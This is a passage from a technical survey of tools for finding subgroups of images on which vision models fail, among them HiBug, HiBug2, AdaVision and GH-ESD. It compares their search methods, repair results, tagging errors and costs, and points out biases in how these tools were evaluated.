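PRIME uses whatever tags RAM produces. *HiBug* (Chen, Li and Xu, 2023) instead proposes choosing attributes to suit the task. A developer describes the task to ChatGPT, which suggests attributes such as hair colour, age or makeup. ChatGPT doesn't see the images, so HiBug uses BLIP to identify these attributes in each image.

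HiBug uses BLIP in three steps. First, it clusters the dataset using features from BLIP's image encoder and picks a few representative images. BLIP then answers questions about those images, such as what colour the person's hair is, and the answers become the possible tags. Finally, BLIP compares every image in the dataset with the tags for each attribute and assigns the best match. HiBug can then compute the debugged model's accuracy for any tag or combination of tags. *SafeFix* (2025) describes a similar use of BLIP, with fixed questions such as "What texture is the main object?"

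Chen and colleagues tested HiBug on the planted weaknesses that Eyuboglu and colleagues had created for Domino. They used the 457 of 880 tests in which the correlation was above 0.7. HiBug named the correlated feature or a synonym in 72.6% of them. It named the right attribute in 84.9%, counting answers such as "female" when the correct one was "male". It also named the rare subclass or a synonym in 66.6% of 99 tests with rare slices.

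HiBug suggests that Domino's success rate on correlations would be about 20%, based on multiplying Domino's average precision-at-10 (50%) by the share of slices Domino named correctly (41%). But the two numbers can't simply be multiplied, because precision-at-10 is not the probability of finding a slice, and a purer slice is probably easier to name. HiBug's own result is still good, though it applies only to the stronger correlations.

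### How fast combinations multiply

*SafeFix* lists 15 colours, 13 backgrounds and 7 textures for one set of photographs. This gives 35 single tags, 391 pairs and 1,365 sets of three. In general, if there are n attributes with m tags each, the number of combinations that use k attributes is

C(n, k) · mᵏ.

With 20 attributes of five tags each, there are 100 single tags, 4,750 pairs, 142,500 sets of three and about 3 million sets of four. Most of these match few images or none, but a simple program would still check every combination against the whole dataset.

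HiBug2, the successor to HiBug, builds combinations of tags one tag at a time and drops any group with fewer than ten images. Adding a tag can never make a group larger, because every silver car in snow is also a silver car. If only eight images show a silver car in snow, the program can skip every combination that adds more tags to those.

Accuracy doesn't behave this way. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of each combination in this table.

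| Classifier's accuracy | Day | Night | Day and night together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cars | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Black cars | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All cars | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy is 80% for each colour and each time of day, so no single tag reveals a weakness. A program that dropped "black" for having average accuracy would miss the black cars at night. HiBug2 therefore prunes by size during the search and uses accuracy only afterwards, to remove groups on which the model does better than on the larger groups containing them. Pruning by size keeps every group of ten or more but discards smaller ones, some of which may be real failures.

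HiBug2's search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination of four attributes, and about 115 times faster for combinations of three. Much of the gain came from building the combinations step by step, since HiBug2 was only 7 and 12 times faster than a version that did this without pruning.

### Hundreds of error slices, but how many faults?

Chen and colleagues used HiBug2 on three bear classifiers: CLIP, BLIP and a small conventional network. They counted a group of images sharing three tags as an error slice if its accuracy fell 20 points below overall accuracy. They found 499 error slices for CLIP, 384 for BLIP and 1,086 for the small network. Some of these slices suggest specific faults. For example, BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included a man-made object, such as a zoo fence.

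These can't be 499 separate faults, because some of the groups must share images. The search used 4,250 images, 850 from each of five classes, and 499 groups of at least ten images would need 4,990 if none overlapped. Among thousands of small groups, some will also have fallen below the threshold by chance.

To test how error slices overlap, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the small network on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Its accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on error slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the other error slices. Repairing one slice can help related ones and harm the rest, so counting error slices is a poor way to compare models.

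### AdaVision: a person steers the search

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* presents a tool that doesn't tag a dataset at all. In AdaVision, a person types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from the 5 billion in LAION-5B. The person marks some of them as passes, failures or off-topic. For the next round, the program mixes the embeddings of up to three relevant images, favouring failures, into one vector u. It then blends u with the embedding t of the description:

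q = [ sin((1 − λ)θ) · u + sin(λθ) · t ] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between u and t, and λ is a random number from 0 to 1. At λ = 1 the new query is the description alone, and at λ = 0 it is the mixture of images. The results drift towards images that resemble earlier failures, and the person can reword the description as a pattern emerges. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions to try.

Forty people with graduate training in machine learning used AdaVision to test strong image classifiers, object detectors and captioning models. They found nearly twice as many failures as they did with a plain CLIP search. One classifier predicted microwaves on kitchen counters that had none, and a commercial detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

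The researchers also compared AdaVision's groups with Domino's for six ImageNet classes. They searched LAION-5B for new images that matched each description and left out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. The table gives the average failure rate on these images, with two ways of naming Domino's groups.

| Source of the descriptions | Large classifier (ViT-H/14) | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
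| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |
| Domino, names from templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, names from a captioner | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| "A photo of" and the class name | 1.3% | 15.7% |

The paper reports that AdaVision's failure rates were two to three times Domino's, and more than three times for the large classifier. This is fairly strong evidence because the tests used new images. The comparison left out Domino's incoherent names, which made up 62% of the template names and 33% of the captions, but including them would probably not have improved Domino's figures.

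However, Domino searched ImageNet's validation images, on which these classifiers make few mistakes, while AdaVision's users could search billions of images for rare scenes. The users also spent up to 20 minutes on each class, and the comparison used the five descriptions with the most failures. The result is therefore better evidence for having people search a very large collection than for naming groups before forming them. AdaVision also relies on CLIP to retrieve images, so it shares CLIP's trouble with negation and relations between objects.

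### Whole hypotheses instead of tags

A list of tags can't fully describe some failures. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" don't show that a person is blocking the view of the bicycle, and no ordinary attribute covers a dumpster that looks like a truck. GH-ESD, whose trend test the previous section described, therefore uses whole sentences.

Zhang and colleagues get these sentences from two sources. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists likely difficulties from a description of the task. The method also collects captions of image regions, finds attributes that recur in them, and turns those into further hypotheses. The matching scores for the trend test come from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It answers yes or no for each object, and the method converts its raw scores for the two answers, z_yes and z_no, into a single number:

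c = exp(z_yes) / ( exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no) ).

If the raw scores are 2 and 0, c is 0.88. Checking each object separately matters when a photograph contains many. For "faces partially hidden by objects", precision-at-10 was 0.80 when the method checked each face and 0.60 when it checked whole images.

On its own object detection benchmark, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, 0.31 for an adapted version of HiBug and 0.28 for an adapted version of FACTS. Its 102 hypotheses were also easier to review than HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations. About 74% of the hypotheses matched a known slice, compared with 36% of the tag combinations.

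A newer tagger doesn't seem to close this gap. When Zhang and colleagues replaced HiBug2's original GPT-4o with either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 0.63 both times. GH-ESD's performance came mostly from general knowledge. Hypotheses from the task description alone scored 0.62, those from the captions alone scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73.

Other recent tools use multimodal models to look for shortcuts in the training data. In *BiasEdit* (2026), such a model lists the attributes of every image, and a statistical test picks out those linked to a class. An image editor then creates counterexamples. For example, it might turn a waterbird's lake into a forest. As with FACTS, a developer still has to check whether the model being debugged relies on the shortcut.

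### Does repairing a subgroup improve the model?

Extra training data tends to improve a model even when it is poorly chosen, so a repair test needs to compare the chosen data with other data. In HiBug2's tests, Chen and colleagues added images that matched the worst slices and compared the results with those from adding the same number of random images.

| Score on separate test images | Original | Random images added | Chosen with HiBug | Chosen with HiBug2 |
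|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 78.0 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 83.9 |
| Human pose estimation | 82.2 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Object detection | 65.1 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.3 |

In classification, random images account for 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained. In object detection, random images hardly helped, and nearly all of the gain came from choosing images by slice. These scores cover all the test images, so they show that choosing by slice was useful, but not that it eliminated the particular faults.

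The AdaVision study tested that as well. The researchers fine-tuned the large classifier on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 groups, and tested it on other images from the same groups. For comparison, they fine-tuned a copy on 600 ordinary web images of the same six classes. They also chose 19 control groups to check whether fine-tuning had caused new errors. For example, a classifier that had learned to label lemons next to tea as "lemon" instead of "consommé" might now mislabel images of consommé.

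| Classifier | Groups it was meant to fix | Control groups | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.6% | 91.3% | 88.4% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary images | 82.5% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| Fine-tuned on AdaVision's images | 91.2% | 91.9% | 88.4% |

Fine-tuning largely fixed the faults without harming performance elsewhere. It worked almost as well on images from Google (76.7% to 90.6%), so the improvement wasn't limited to LAION's images. But ordinary web images of the same classes produced more than half of the improvement. The study covers only six classes and one round of repair, and smaller models may lose more of their earlier performance.

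GH-ESD's repair test is less conclusive. Fine-tuning a detector on photographs of bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. A second version of the fine-tuning, which gave more weight to groups with high losses, reached 33.6. These groups were defined partly by whether a person was blocking the view of a bicycle. But the second version also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, that was five times as high, so some of the gain may have come from that rather than from the groups.

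Zhang and colleagues also repaired two classifiers using slices from several methods, then measured accuracy on the worst-performing group. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 90.4% with GH-ESD, 89.8% with Domino and 89.6% with *LADDER* (2024), a method that uses language to find attributes whose absence is associated with errors. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On CelebA, accuracy was 88.2% with GH-ESD and 82.7% with Domino. A slice from clustering can therefore be good enough for repair, even if its name is poor.

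### When the tags are wrong

A tagged group has a clear meaning only if its tags are right. When Rezaei and colleagues checked RAM on 100 butterfly photographs, about 87% of its tags were correct and it found about 82% of those that applied. If the errors for different tags were independent, about 66% of the images in a group defined by three tags would belong there (0.87³), and the group would include only 55% of the images that should be in it (0.82³). BLIP-2 also makes errors. *IntCoOp* (2024) reports that its answers agreed with the correct attributes about 85% of the time on 215 generated images.

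Absent attributes are particularly difficult to identify from tags. *LADDER* defines its slices by a missing attribute, such as collapsed lungs without a chest drain, but a missing tag may only mean that the tagger failed to detect the drain.

Tags can also be inconsistent. HiBug tagged the ages of people in photographs as "young", "teens" and "12", which could divide similar images among three groups. HiBug2 fixes the list of tags before it assigns them. Chen and colleagues argue that the remaining mistakes are unlikely to matter, because a few wrong images hardly change a group's average. This is reasonable for large groups, but HiBug2 keeps groups of ten. Suppose a model is right on 75% of all images but on only four of the eight that belong in a group. Adding two wrongly tagged images that the model got right raises the group's accuracy from 50% to 60%, which is no longer 20 points below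 the average.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, try to correct for such mistakes. Safety experts choose the attributes, CLIP assigns the tags, and a search program looks for weak combinations. People check a sample of the tags to estimate π, the share of the tagged group that really fits, and ν, the share of the untagged group that really doesn't. If E₁ and E₀ are the measured error rates of the two groups, the corrected rate for images that fit is

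( ν·E₁ − (1 − π)·E₀ ) / ( π + ν − 1 ).

In the earlier example of faces with hats, 56% of the tagged faces really had hats, and the tagged group's measured error rate was 19%. If 98% of the untagged faces had no hats, the untagged group's error rate would be 5.5%. The formula gives (0.98 × 19 − 0.44 × 5.5) / 0.54, which recovers the true error rate of 30% for faces with hats. The correction becomes unstable when the tags are very poor. If π were 0.07, as it was for pale skin, the denominator would be 0.05, and an error of one point in E₁ would shift the answer by about 20 points.

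The formula works only if the tagger's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model being debugged, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that they are sometimes related. A distant or half-hidden pedestrian, for example, may be hard for both. They derive extra terms for this case, but estimating them takes a lot of human labelling, so their practical method leaves them out.

### What tagging costs

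Tagging accounts for over 95% of HiBug2's running time, so the fast search does little to reduce the total. One query to GPT-4V took about six seconds per image, and a run on 10,000 images took about half an hour with 50 queries in parallel. The developer can reuse the tags for later versions of the model, but adding an attribute requires going through the images again.

Zhang and colleagues compared three models for checking hypotheses on a set of ordinary photographs. SigLIP took 0.1 seconds per 1,000 images, not counting the time to compute the embeddings, and reached a precision-at-10 of 0.51. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 10 seconds and reached 0.69, while GPT-4o took five minutes and reached 0.71. These times appear to be for one hypothesis, so checking 102 hypotheses on 10,000 images would take under two minutes with SigLIP, almost three hours with Qwen and about three and a half days with GPT-4o.

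### Tests that share the method's vocabulary

Many of HiBug's tests used CelebA, whose labels include sex, age, glasses, hats, neckties and makeup. ChatGPT's suggestions for describing faces included all of these. The planted weakness was therefore often something a language model would list straight away, so we can learn little from these tests about how HiBug would handle a less obvious weakness, such as raindrops on a lens.

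GH-ESD's benchmark has a similar bias. Experts wrote its hypotheses as sentences, the same form as GH-ESD's output. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the detectors' predictions with the correct answers for errors outside the listed slices. This makes scoring cleaner but removes every failure the experts hadn't named. In the comparison of 102 hypotheses with 3,666 tag combinations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had helped write the hypotheses, judged which ones matched the known slices.

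Other tests give a different ranking. In the CB-SLICE comparison described earlier, Domino had a higher precision-at-10 than HiBug2 on three of the four datasets. In the GH-ESD paper's own test on Waterbirds, Domino and GH-ESD both scored 1.00. The advantage of describing images first is clearest for object detection, where a description can refer to one object and its surroundings.

### What clustering finds that nobody listed

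Clustering is most useful when nobody has thought to list the cause of the errors beforehand. In the VibE session on faces, for example, images of one woman dominated the worst cluster, and a list of facial attributes would have had no entry for her.

In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) ran a more controlled test on chest X-rays. They trained classifiers with planted weaknesses and searched for them with Domino's clustering method. To describe a cluster of errors, they looked for words that were more prominent in its reports and metadata than in those of correctly classified patients from the same class. In one test, they had flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal X-rays during training. The word "portable" came up repeatedly, although nobody had proposed it as a hypothesis. It pointed to the cause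 because portable machines take frontal views. Without clustering, the same analysis of words gave only "normal".

The clusters weren't especially pure. With image embeddings, their precision-at-10 was 0.667, about the same as the planted group's share of all errors (67.2%). Clustering still helped to find the right word. Images were less necessary when the metadata already recorded the relevant attribute. In a test with rare side views, clustering the metadata alone scored 0.909, compared with 0.621 for the images alone.

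The two approaches work well together. HiBug uses clusters to decide which images to ask about, and AdaVision uses the embeddings of failures to refine a description. A developer can also combine them with separate tools by clustering the images to get ideas, writing each idea as a tag or sentence, and having a multimodal model apply it to new images, including ones the debugged model got right. The developer can then re-cluster the errors that no confirmed description covers to get more ideas.
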